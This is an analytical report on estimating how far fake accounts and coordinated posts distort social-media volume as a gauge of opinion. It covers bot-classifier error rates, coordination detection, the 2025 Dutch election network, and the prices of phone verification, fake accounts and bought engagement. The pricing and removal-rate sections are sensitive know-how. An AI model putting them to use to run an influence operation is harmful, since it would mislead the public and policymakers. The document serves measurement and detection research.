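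An operator has to buy more fake posts each week, however, to keep up the appearance of weekly growth. A steady 20,000 a week raises volume only once, and volume falls by a sixth when the operator stops. Comparisons between months a year apart are harder to fake for long, because the operator has to keep posting throughout the period measured.

The same arithmetic also applies to a reported rise, such as INK's 157% for social conversations about data centres. If genuine conversation had stayed flat, 157 of every 257 posts in the second quarter of 2026, or 61%, would have had to be fake. That is hard to believe without direct evidence of a very large operation, especially since Google searches were also rising.

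### Why more data does not help

Collecting more posts does not reduce the error from fake ones, which equals the fake share times (1 − *s*). In the AI-bill example, with 20,000 fakes among 120,000 posts, a random sample of 1,200 posts would show about 50% support with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Counting all 120,000 would narrow the margin to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be about 10 points above the true figure of 40%.

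A similar problem affects data without fakes if the people who appear in it differ from those who do not. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always the product of three quantities:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, *σ* is how much people's answers vary, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero. Meng estimated *ρ* at −0.005 for reported Trump support in a large 2016 survey. With 1% of eligible voters in the data, the square root is about 10, so even this small correlation produces an error of about 0.05*σ*. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*, which equals 0.05*σ* when *n* is 400. The survey's roughly 2.3 million answers therefore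 gave an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found an even worse case in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination, and in May 2021 its estimate was 17 points too high. At its worst, it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. A survey panel with about 1,000 responses a week, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was about 4 points off.

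*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply on behalf of the Facebook survey, objected that Meng's framework does not help anyone judge whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The objection is sound in principle, because a constant bias disappears when an analyst subtracts one week from the next. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so its trend was wrong too. A share of fake posts that changes from week to week would distort a trend in the same way.

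Meng's formula also assumes that every recorded answer can be trusted. Fake posts break that assumption, so they introduce an error separate from the one caused by unrepresentative users. The two errors can partly cancel if the fakes favour a side whose real supporters post less, but an analyst can't tell from the count whether they do.

### When real people respond to the fakes

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of genuine posts. But some people will answer a fake post, or join in because a subject seems popular, so the effect of fakes depends heavily on how many genuine posts they prompt and on which side. Suppose an operator adds 10,000 fakes in favour of the AI bill and each one prompts one extra genuine post. If all the extra posts agree with the fakes, observed support reaches 50%, as it would with 20,000 fakes and no extra genuine posts. If they all object, it reaches only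 41.7%. Deleting the fakes would then leave 45.5% support in the first case and 36.4% in the second, instead of the original 40%.

Fake accounts can distort the measure by pushing a topic onto a list of trending topics. Twitter said it chose trends by looking for rises in volume above the norm, which are easy to fake. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) reports over 19,000 fake trends promoted by more than 108,000 accounts, some of them hijacked from real users. The fake trends made up at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

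Getting onto the trending list added few tweets. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) studied 418 hashtags in Turkey and 75 in India that organised campaigns had pushed towards the list. Hashtags normally trend because an event makes people tweet. These had no outside event behind them, so after removing the campaigns' own tweets the researchers could estimate how many people tweeted because of the list. New tweets rose by 60% to 130%, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect faded quickly.

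Even a full day at that rate would add 1,440 posts. That is under 1.5% of the 100,000 posts about the AI bill, but a large addition to the 2,000 that mention the bill's number. Schlessinger and colleagues think their estimate may be too low because they left out anyone who followed a person already using the hashtag. They also found that the list brought in smaller accounts outside the campaign's own network, so the few extra tweets may have come from people the campaign could not otherwise reach.

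Comments can also move the measure. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts for Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to about a million Facebook users. They randomly varied whether users saw no comments under a post, two supportive ones, two opposing ones, or one of each. Showing comments raised engagement by 13%, but this was only 65 more people in every 100,000, because few people engage with an advertisement at all. Opposing comments raised the number of comments, reactions and shares by about 43%, while supportive ones had little effect.

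In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Engagement with the post had risen while support for its cause fell, so a measure weighted by engagement would have moved in the wrong direction. The comments in both experiments came from real users, but readers who cannot recognise a fake would presumably react to it the same way. Donati and Song hid new comments as they arrived, so their figures leave out any effect of comments prompting further comments.

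Adding more accounts may also bring diminishing returns. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) traced how retweets passed between coordinated accounts and everyone else. Links between the two groups levelled off at about half of all links in a retweet chain, however many coordinated accounts took part. "Coordinated" here includes real people acting together, such as fans, so the limit may differ for fake accounts alone.

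Simulations tend to give more dramatic results. *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019) modelled people who keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of participants could be enough for their side to prevail in two cases out of three. Without bots, each side won half the time, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). In the model in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019), the diversity of information dropped sharply once bots' infiltration of the network passed about 1%.

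These thresholds depend on the modellers' rules for how people react, and a larger simulation does not show whether those rules are right. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 AI-driven agents and stated that the resulting shifts do not estimate real-world persuasion. The field studies are a better guide to the AI bill, and the effects they measured were small in absolute terms. But their results are averages, so we can learn little from them about the rare fake post that thousands of real people answer.

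## Estimate how much of the volume is fake

The formulas in the previous section calculate the error from the fake share, which the analyst must estimate first. Researchers do this by scoring individual accounts for signs of automation, or by searching a collection of posts for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

Researchers who count bots on Twitter, now X, have mostly used Botometer, a free service from Indiana University. When a user enters an account's name, Botometer fetches the account's recent tweets and connections, computes about a thousand features from them, and uses a classifier to combine the features into a bot score between 0 and 1 (Elmas 2026, *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*).

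*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* sorts Botometer's features into six groups: profile, friends, wider network, timing, language and emotion. An account looks more like a bot if its profile still has the default settings, its username looks random, it is new, or it tweets constantly and mostly repeats other people. Botometer's makers trained it on accounts that people had labelled, so a high score means an account resembles the bots in that collection.

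Botometer has no official cut-off, so each researcher chooses one. The most common choice is 0.5, but *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) cites studies that used 0.43 and 0.76. It also cites probably the best-known result from the tool, Bessi and Ferrara's estimate that social bots wrote 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election.

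Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets posted by nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016. Twitter limited account lookups, so they scored only the 50,000 most active accounts. These were about 2% of the accounts but had written 12.6 million tweets, about 60% of the total. Of these accounts, 7,183 scored above 0.5 and were counted as bots, and they had written about 2.3 million tweets. By applying the same proportions to the remaining accounts, Bessi and Ferrara estimated that roughly 400,000 accounts, nearly 15%, were bots and had written 3.8 million tweets, nearly 19% of the conversation.

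The evidence for bots' share of tweets is much better than the evidence for their share of accounts. If none of the unscored accounts were bots, the 2.3 million tweets from suspected bots would still make up 11% of the conversation, compared with the published 19%. But the 7,183 suspected bots would make up under 0.3% of the 2.8 million accounts, compared with the published 15%. The true share of accounts is probably somewhere in between. The unscored accounts averaged three tweets each in five weeks, while the suspected bots averaged more than 300, so it is hard to believe that bots were as common among the quiet accounts as among the busiest.

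In a study of the 2018 midterms, Yang and colleagues found that hyperactive accounts, which are over-represented in any sample of tweets, were more likely than probable voters to behave suspiciously and to share links to unreliable sources. Accounts chosen with equal probability resembled voters much more closely. Analysts who count posts should therefore estimate the fake share of posts, and those who count accounts should estimate the fake share of accounts from a sample chosen with equal probability.

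The fake share also changes from day to day. After the televised 2016 debates, tweets from people rose proportionally more than tweets from suspected bots. A five-week average can therefore be too high for the busiest days and too low for the quiet ones.

### How often the scores are wrong

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify: those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, 928 bots (most of them self-declared), 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled. They scored every account daily for three months in 2019, then drew a large random sample in which 15% of the accounts were bots, a common estimate of the share on Twitter at the time.

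With a cut-off of 0.76, 59% of the accounts that Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots in the sample. When the people in the sample were all German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and it missed about 90% of the bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expect it to do worse on real Twitter data, where many bots pretend to be people.

The scores also changed over time. Within the three months, 27.2% of the 928 bots had scores on both sides of the cut-off, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Two researchers who scored the same accounts a month apart could therefore count different numbers of bots even if nobody had changed how they tweeted.

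According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then examined all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. One had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had barely tweeted, which may have left the classifier with little data. Partial automation therefore explains very few of the errors.

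The makers had a better defence on their website, where they warned that treating everyone above an arbitrary score as a bot was "probably not the best way to think about it". That advice is reasonable for someone inspecting a suspicious account, but an analyst estimating the fake share has to turn the scores into a count. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser considered comparing the whole distribution of scores instead, but advised against it because collections with the same proportion of bots produced differently shaped distributions.

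The makers also released a fourth version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it was better overall, but thought its training data for other languages was still inadequate. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports that this version had an AUC of 0.99 in tests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The makers' original papers reported 0.94, while Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured 0.85 when they tested the third version on their accounts. A tool with a high AUC can still give an unusable count when bots are rare, because mislabeling a small share of the many real people can produce more false bots than there are true ones. The AUC does not reflect this, since it stays the same whether bots make up half of the accounts or 1% of them.

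### Correcting the count for errors

If the analyst knows how often the classifier is wrong, a short calculation can correct the total. Let *f* be the true fake share, *r* the fraction of fakes that the classifier catches and *e* the fraction of real people that it wrongly flags. The flagged fraction *b* includes both kinds of account:

*b* = *fr* + (1 − *f*)*e*

Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = (*b* − *e*) / (*r* − *e*)

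Suppose a classifier flags 15% of the accounts that posted about an AI bill. It catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people. The true share of bots is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%. Out of 1,000 accounts, about 71 are bots, and the classifier flags 57 of them along with 93 of the 929 people. Deleting all 150 flagged accounts would remove 93 people and leave 14 bots in the data.

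The result depends heavily on *e*. With 15% of accounts flagged and a classifier that catches 80% of bots, the estimates are:

| People wrongly flagged | Corrected share of bots |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% |
| 5% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 12% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 0% |

The catch rate matters less than the false-positive rate, which is how often the classifier labels people as bots. If the classifier caught 60% of bots instead of 80%, the corrected share would rise from 7% to 10%. Bessi and Ferrara's estimate that 15% of accounts were bots therefore needs a false-positive rate measured on people tweeting about that election, and they did not have one.

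The correction fails if the classifier flags people almost as often as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German test implies that, with a cut-off of 0.76, Botometer flagged 10% of the bots and about 5.6% of the people. It would therefore flag 5.6% of accounts in a group with no bots and 6.3% in a group with 15% bots, too small a difference to be useful. An earlier study with the same cut-off had reported that 9.9% of the followers of Germany's national parties were social bots. Correcting that figure with the German error rates gives an absurd share of about 98%. Error rates measured on politicians evidently do not apply to ordinary followers.

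For this reason an analyst has to measure the error rates on the same collection of accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking a random sample of both the flagged and unflagged accounts by hand, with separate samples for each language or topic if the collection includes more than one. They trust experienced researchers who combine a classifier with close inspection, but Elmas cites experiments in which people were poor at recognising automated accounts, so the hand check may also contain errors.

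Running a classifier on accounts that almost certainly belong to real people would measure *e* directly. Yang and colleagues assembled such a group in 2018 from tweets with the hashtag #ivoted, keeping 8,092 accounts that had posted a picture of someone who had just voted. One researcher did the sorting in about 30 hours. If a classifier flagged 800 of these accounts, its *e* for the group would be about 10%. The figure for other people could be higher, because those who post pictures of themselves may be easier to recognise as human.

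In a count of posts, a classifier's errors should be weighted by how much each misclassified account posts. Constant tweeting is one sign of a bot, so a classifier is likely to mistake prolific people for bots more often than quiet ones. If the 93 people wrongly flagged in the example post five times as often as the other people, the classifier wrongly flags 36% of human posts, instead of 10%.

### Finding accounts that act alike

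A bot score measures automation, so even a perfect classifier would miss a hired worker who posts under ten names by hand. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, look instead for signs that accounts share an operator. They reason that an operator can't easily check how much effort each worker makes. The workers have no stake in the cause, so they cut corners by posting the same text from several accounts, and they tend to work office hours. Real activists are more likely to write their own messages and to pick up ideas from friends over days.

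Testing this idea requires accounts already identified as fake by other means. South Korea's secret service ran a covert Twitter campaign during the 2012 presidential election, and court records included a list of its accounts taken from agents' laptops. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) compared these accounts with ordinary users from the same period and found that traces of coordination distinguished the agents better than the traits of individual accounts that bot detectors use. The team then used those traces to find other likely accounts, and checked them by reading their messages and looking up whether they were still active. The known and suspected accounts had only a limited impact on political discussion on Twitter.

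To search for such traces, an analyst draws a network in which each account is a point. Suppose accounts A and B both post "This AI bill will kill small firms" at 9:14, and B and C share the same obscure link a minute later. The analyst connects A to B and B to C, then removes any connection that could easily be chance. The accounts that remain connected are the suspects. A and C may belong to the same group through B, even though they never posted the same thing.

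Schoch and colleagues linked two accounts if they had posted the same text within a minute of each other, or had retweeted the same tweet within a minute of each other at least ten times. They tested this rule on 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets each, taken from Twitter's published lists and the South Korean records. On average it caught 74% of a campaign's accounts. It caught more than 80% of the accounts of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. It also linked the company's fake Black Lives Matter activists to its fake Trump supporters, which would be hard to do by comparing their opinions.

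They also estimated how often the rule flags innocent people. They tested it on users from the country the campaign was targeting who tweeted about as often as the fake accounts. Random users in other countries are unlikely to post the same text as a campaign, so testing on them would understate the rule's errors. A second comparison group had also used the campaign's hashtags. In the American case, the rule wrongly flagged about 1% of the comparison users.

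A low rate of false flags makes the correction much less fragile. If a rule catches 80% of fakes, wrongly flags 1% of people and flags 5% of all accounts in a debate, the corrected fake share is 5.1%. Doubling the false-flag rate to 2% lowers it to 3.8%. With the imaginary bot classifier, by contrast, raising the false-flag rate by two points lowered the estimate from 7.1% to 4.4%.

The 74% may be too high for campaigns that nobody has caught. Twitter supplied nearly all the lists and did not disclose how it had found the accounts. If it had also looked for copied tweets, the rule would score well because it repeats Twitter's method. The South Korean accounts are the best check on this, since they came from a criminal case. But they date from 2012, and a language model can now give every account its own wording.

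Operators have also changed their habits over time. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* connects accounts that share the same links and compares the time between their posts with a baseline. The Chinese and Iranian campaigns dated 2019 showed little or no more near-simultaneous sharing than the baseline, while later campaigns from both countries resembled an earlier Russian one. An analyst who looked only for links posted within minutes of each other would have missed the 2019 campaigns.

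### Where to set the threshold

The threshold determines how much similarity counts as suspicious. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, set theirs by looking for gaps in the data. From every post that X classified as Japanese from May 2024 to March 2026, they studied 1,065,150 accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. After removing links, emoji, spaces and other superficial differences, they counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. The most repeated text appeared in 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before the removal.

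An account counted as coordinated if at least half of its posts were coordinated texts. Hardly any accounts were near this boundary. About 63% used such texts for over 95% of their posts, and about 14% for less than 5%. Moving the boundary therefore made little difference. The share of coordinated accounts was 69% with the boundary at 50%, 72% at 30%, and 67% at 70%. When a small change in the boundary moves an estimate by 20 points, the data have no natural dividing line, and the estimate depends largely on where the analyst put the boundary.

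X's suspensions support this result. The platform had suspended 96.8% of the 734,173 coordinated accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the others. Ichikawa and colleagues do not treat this as a measure of accuracy, because X does not publish why it suspends individual accounts and may have suspended some for reasons other than coordination.

The same study shows the risk of applying one platform-wide fake share to every subject. Copied text made up 96% of these accounts' posts, but the content was overwhelmingly non-political. Someone who applied that figure to Chinese-language posts about AI regulation would conclude, without any evidence about that subject, that almost none were genuine.

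The fake share also depends on which activity the analyst counts. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023), a study of the 2017 French election, identified 0.28% of users as coordinated. These accounts produced 5% to 10% of retweets and wrote at least 18.7% of the tweets with the hashtag #MacronLeaks. The study had no independent list of fake accounts to check these figures against.

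Some thresholds for detecting coordinated accounts cannot be used to estimate what share of accounts is fake. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 British election. The method they adopted measures how similar each pair of influential users is, and labels both users as coordinated if the pair's score is in the top 1%. This rule flags some users even when nobody is coordinating, because there is always a most similar 1%. That is acceptable for their purpose, which was to study how far the flagged accounts spread posts. They also warn that their labels show only coordination, because the data cannot establish whether an account is authentic.

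### When real activists look coordinated

If the 400 members of the artists' group described earlier all paste the same sentence against AI-generated art at random moments over twelve hours that Tuesday, each has about a two-thirds chance of posting within a minute of somebody else. An analyst who links two accounts after a single match would flag about 270 real people, but one who requires ten matches between the same two accounts would flag none. Ichikawa and colleagues' rule would not flag them either, unless one member posted the sentence more than three times and it made up at least half of the other members' posts.

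Schoch and colleagues found that ordinary retweeting produced the most false positives, especially among Venezuelan users. Supporters of a cause often retweet its leaders without anyone paying them to. The researchers therefore excluded retweets of fellow members from their main rule and kept only copied tweets and near-simultaneous retweets of the same post.

They also tried the rule on #allesindenArm, a German campaign that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants matched one another no more often than randomly chosen users did. This is reassuring, but the participants wrote personal messages about why they had been vaccinated, so the test was easier than one on a campaign whose members paste a prepared sentence.

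Ichikawa and colleagues' rule flagged 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts over a single month, compared with 63% of the Chinese-language accounts. Some of the 10.7% may be spam, but the rule would also flag a person who mostly posts "good morning" every day. Before reporting such a figure as the share of fake accounts, an analyst should read a random sample of the flagged accounts' posts to see what they were repeating.

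### The Dutch election of 2025

The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws and Trollrensics, a group that tracks fake accounts, mapped who was retweeting popular X posts about the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, by Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, reports that they found over 550 fake accounts in a network that was still running. Since October the accounts had produced more than 23,000 posts, nearly all retweets of Dutch political content.

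Several signs suggest that the accounts were fake. Some used the names of celebrities or first names that do not exist in Dutch, some retweeted dozens of posts within minutes, and some changed their names and pictures during the investigation. X had also begun to show where accounts were based, and at least 225 of these were in Nigeria. It is very unlikely that 225 Dutch emigrants there were all retweeting the same parties. Dutch News' *Foreign "troll army" skewed election campaign towards far right* (2025) adds that analysts doubted some of the other locations, such as the United States and Germany.

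The retweets mostly promoted the far-right parties Forum voor Democratie and PVV, while the more moderate VVD and CDA received one retweet each. Lidewij de Vos, leader of Forum voor Democratie, replied that 500 accounts could not have had a decisive influence when half a million people had voted for the party. Her argument about votes is reasonable, and SIDN's *How an international troll network tried to meddle in the Dutch election* reports that the researchers found no evidence of an unfair election. But her argument does not show how much the accounts distorted social-media volume.

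Calculating a fake share from the 23,000 requires the total number of posts about the election, which the investigators do not give. The network's share would be 2.3% if there were a million posts and under 0.5% if there were five million. Either figure would be a minimum, since the investigators believed they had missed many accounts. Trollrensics later found tens of thousands more, mostly in Nigeria, Ghana and Ivory Coast, according to SIDN, which manages the Dutch .nl domain and whose fund helped pay for the work. The final report, HEIO Consortium's *Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory* (2026), describes large networks on three platforms, including around 23,000 accounts from Vietnam.

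Fake accounts could dominate a small part of the debate even if they were a tiny share of the total. RTL found 161 accounts whose followers were mostly fake. These were mainly small, anonymous accounts with polarising posts, and an analyst who weighted opinions by follower count would have given them far too much influence.

Nobody has established who ran the network. Several experts thought Russia was probably involved, while the Dutch domestic intelligence service said it had no indications of a large state-backed campaign aimed at the Netherlands. The fake share can be estimated without knowing who was responsible, because the posts would distort a count no matter who paid for them.

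In spring 2026, Trollrensics saw some of the same accounts following Hungarian accounts that supported Viktor Orbán. They retweeted little this time, so they would have added few posts to a count. The Hungarian evidence is also weaker. One of the pro-Orbán accounts had 6,461 followers. About half looked like American Trump supporters, and only 744 were identifiably Hungarian. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa think the apparent Americans were probably part of the Nigerian network, but some may have been real, since Orbán has admirers in the United States.

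They also treat usernames that end in a string of digits as a clear sign of mass-produced accounts. Elmas's figures suggest that this is a poor sign on its own. About 8.8% of accounts active on Twitter had such a name, compared with 9.6% of accounts that members of the public had checked on Botometer because they seemed suspicious. Twitter itself gave such names to new users.

### What an outsider can still compute in 2026

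Public bot scores have largely disappeared. People ran a record 79,621 checks on Botometer in January 2023. Twitter then restricted access to its data, and by early July checks had fallen to zero. The service returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores, so it can't help judge accounts opened since then to post about AI policy.

Data have become more expensive too. Yang and colleagues collected 60 million tweets in 2018 through a free service, but X now charges for bulk access. Schoch and colleagues got their comparison users from a commercial monitoring company. Seven people worked on the Dutch project for months, and SIDN's fund paid for its software, storage and staff. Few analysts have an archive like the one Ichikawa and colleagues used, which contained every post in one language for almost two years.

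Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including independence from commercial interests, can obtain public data. Those whom a national regulator has vetted can also request data that are not public. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. That would include a university team's study of fake accounts in a Dutch election, but not a lobbying firm's measurement of American support for an AI bill.

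Platforms have better evidence than outsiders do, such as the internet addresses accounts log in from, but outsiders cannot rely on them to report what they find. Dutch News' *Beware the trolls, institute tells government as elections near* (2026) reports that company representatives told Dutch MPs they had detected few or no attempts at disinformation before the 2025 election. But RTL's journalists had identified hundreds of suspect accounts in a single day.

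A search for copied text is the most practical method left, because it works on nearly any platform and requires only the posts, the accounts that posted them and the times of posting. But the analyst needs all the posts on the subject, or all the posts from a chosen set of accounts. In a random 1% sample, the chance that both posts in a matching pair are included is one in 10,000, so a heavily coordinated campaign could look like unconnected people posting independently. A complete week of posts on one bill is therefore more useful than a small sample of a whole year.

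An analyst with the 2,000 posts that mention an AI bill's number could search them for copied text, then pick 400 accounts at random and inspect each one by hand, including its listed location if the platform shows it. If the analyst judges 60 of those accounts (15%) to be fake, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 3.5 points, and any misjudged accounts add further error. The copied text gives a minimum that is less open to dispute, if the analyst has ruled out slogans pasted from real campaigns.

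These figures give a range for genuine opinion. Suppose the posts are split evenly for and against the bill, and the analyst estimates that 2% to 15% are fake. If all the fakes supported the bill, genuine support was between 41% and 49%. If the analyst cannot tell which side the fakes took, genuine support could have been anywhere from 41% to 59%.

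## Price fake volume with and without AI-written text

An operator needed 20,000 fake posts to make opinion on the imagined AI bill look evenly split, and could publish them from 4,000 accounts at five posts each. Few people with an interest in the bill would pay a million dollars for that, but almost any of them could pay a few hundred.

The operator has to pay for accounts, for text, for delivery (logging in and publishing the posts) and for new accounts to replace those the platform removes. With *A* accounts at price *a*, a fraction *q* of accounts that need replacing, *F* posts whose text costs *c* each, and delivery costs *D*:

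cost = *Aa*(1 + *q*) + *Fc* + *D*

A language model lowers *c*. How far that lowers the whole bill depends on how large *Fc* was to begin with.

### What an account costs

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, to check that a real person is signing up. Sellers get around this SMS verification by offering temporary numbers that receive the code for a customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which gives the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

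According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. A script collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of platform and country. The average gives more weight to sellers with more verifications in stock. The index uses asking prices and does not record how many verifications people bought. A seller could also exaggerate its stock.

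For the year to July 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages:

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

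The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Such rules do little to protect a debate on X, because an account registered in a cheap country can post about a bill in an expensive one. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The team found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. A campaign on X about an AI bill would probably not affect account prices either.

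Some paid verifications fail to produce an account. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another, largely because the two supplied different kinds of phone number. If an operator pays for failures too, a ten-cent verification costs 11 cents per working account at a 90% success rate and 48 cents at 21%. The 4,000 accounts would cost between $444 and $1,905, instead of $400. The upper figure is probably too high for X, since the tests were on Facebook and a seller may not charge for failures. According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a US number for X cost 8 cents, and Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called X "quite lax compared to others". Samuel Woolley, who reviewed the study for Science, told Reuters that its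 method of measuring the cost was sound.

### What platforms remove

A fake account is worth more the longer it lasts. Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run six rounds of tests on how long fake accounts last by buying fake engagement and tracking how platforms respond.

For the 2025 round of *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) opened 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They ordered engagement from ten sellers and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. They traced these to 30,011 accounts and checked how many still existed five weeks later.

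The table combines those results with the prices of a ready-made fake account and a "basket" of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. The basket prices come from *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land.

| Platform | Accounts removed | One fake account | Basket of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 96% | €0.715 | €3.52 |
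| X | 82% | €0.013 | €12.08 |
| YouTube | 55% | €0.067 | €12.05 |
| Bluesky | 55% | €0.116 | €1.41 |
| Facebook | 39% | €0.086 | €2.73 |
| Instagram | 22% | €0.008 | €1.73 |
| TikTok | 4% | €0.072 | €2.36 |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, the highest in any round. This is an unweighted average across the seven platforms, so VKontakte counts as much as Facebook. VKontakte removed only 2% in 2024, and its sudden improvement accounts for a good part of the rise. But the other five platforms in both rounds also improved, from an average of 18% to 40%, and X went from 50% to 82%. The 2025 check came a week later than the 2024 one, which would explain only a little of the rise.

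Fake engagement can remain after the accounts that produced it are removed. On VKontakte, 70% of it remained after four weeks, although nearly all the accounts were gone. On X, 43% remained. For TikTok, the report gives 83% in its text and 68% in a table. The 83% is more likely to be right, because the text lists TikTok among the weaker platforms, behind Facebook, where 79% remained.

For the operator in the AI-bill example, the relevant figure is X's removal of 82% of the accounts over five weeks. If X removed the same share of the remaining accounts each week, that share would be about 29%. Maintaining 4,000 accounts would then take about 1,160 replacements a week, or $116 at ten cents each. An operator who wants only one week of volume can avoid most of that cost, since 71% of the accounts would still be there at the end of the week. The accounts in the NATO test belonged to sellers who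 reuse them for many customers, so X may remove them faster or slower than accounts that one operator opened for one campaign.

### How prices have moved since 2018

Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* that removing accounts should raise prices, because sellers must replace the lost accounts and pass on the cost. Rising prices would then be a sign that a platform is acting against fake accounts. X fits this argument, since it removed the most accounts of any Western platform and had the most expensive basket. But VKontakte removed more than X, and its basket cost less than a third as much. YouTube and Bluesky removed the same share, but YouTube's basket cost more than eight times as much as Bluesky's. A high price is therefore weak evidence of good enforcement.

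Between 2018 and 2022, basket prices stayed roughly level overall, though YouTube's fell by about two-thirds. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, found that prices then fell on every platform except VKontakte. They paid €58 for 24,258 comments, likes, shares and views, compared with €168 for 27,309 in the 2022 round. In 2025 prices fell again on Facebook and TikTok. They also fell on VKontakte, after a slight rise in 2024, but rose on X.

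Language models became widely available between the 2022 and 2024 purchases, but the evidence that they caused the price drop is weak. The team mostly bought likes, shares and views, which contain no text, and used different sellers in the two rounds. Comments, where AI would help most, still cost several times as much as likes in 2024, which the researchers attributed to the labour involved.

In the 2025 round, €252 almost certainly paid for a separate test with advertisements, though PPC Land reports that it bought over 100,000 units of engagement. One passage of the NATO report supports PPC Land, but the report's summary assigns the €252 to the advertisement test. The detailed account of that test lists €130 for 206,234 views and 200 likes, and €121 for 17,442 comments on the same posts, a total of €251. The report also says that the experiment involved ten cryptocurrency payments worth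 about $230 in all. That may be what the other engagement cost, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues do not connect the two.

The €121 works out at 0.7 cents per comment, but that average is a poor guide to the price because delivery varied by platform. Instagram received more than three times the number ordered, X received about a quarter, and TikTok received none. A buyer on X would have paid much more than 0.7 cents per comment.

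### Paying people to write

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of hiring people to write posts with the cost of using a language model. Its prices are out of date, but its method still applies.

If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*. Musser took both numbers from press reports about Russian operations. Job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 and an undercover reporter's job offer in 2022 implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Workers had to write five or six tweets an hour if they worked on Twitter accounts, or 20 to 25 comments an hour if they replied to other people's posts.

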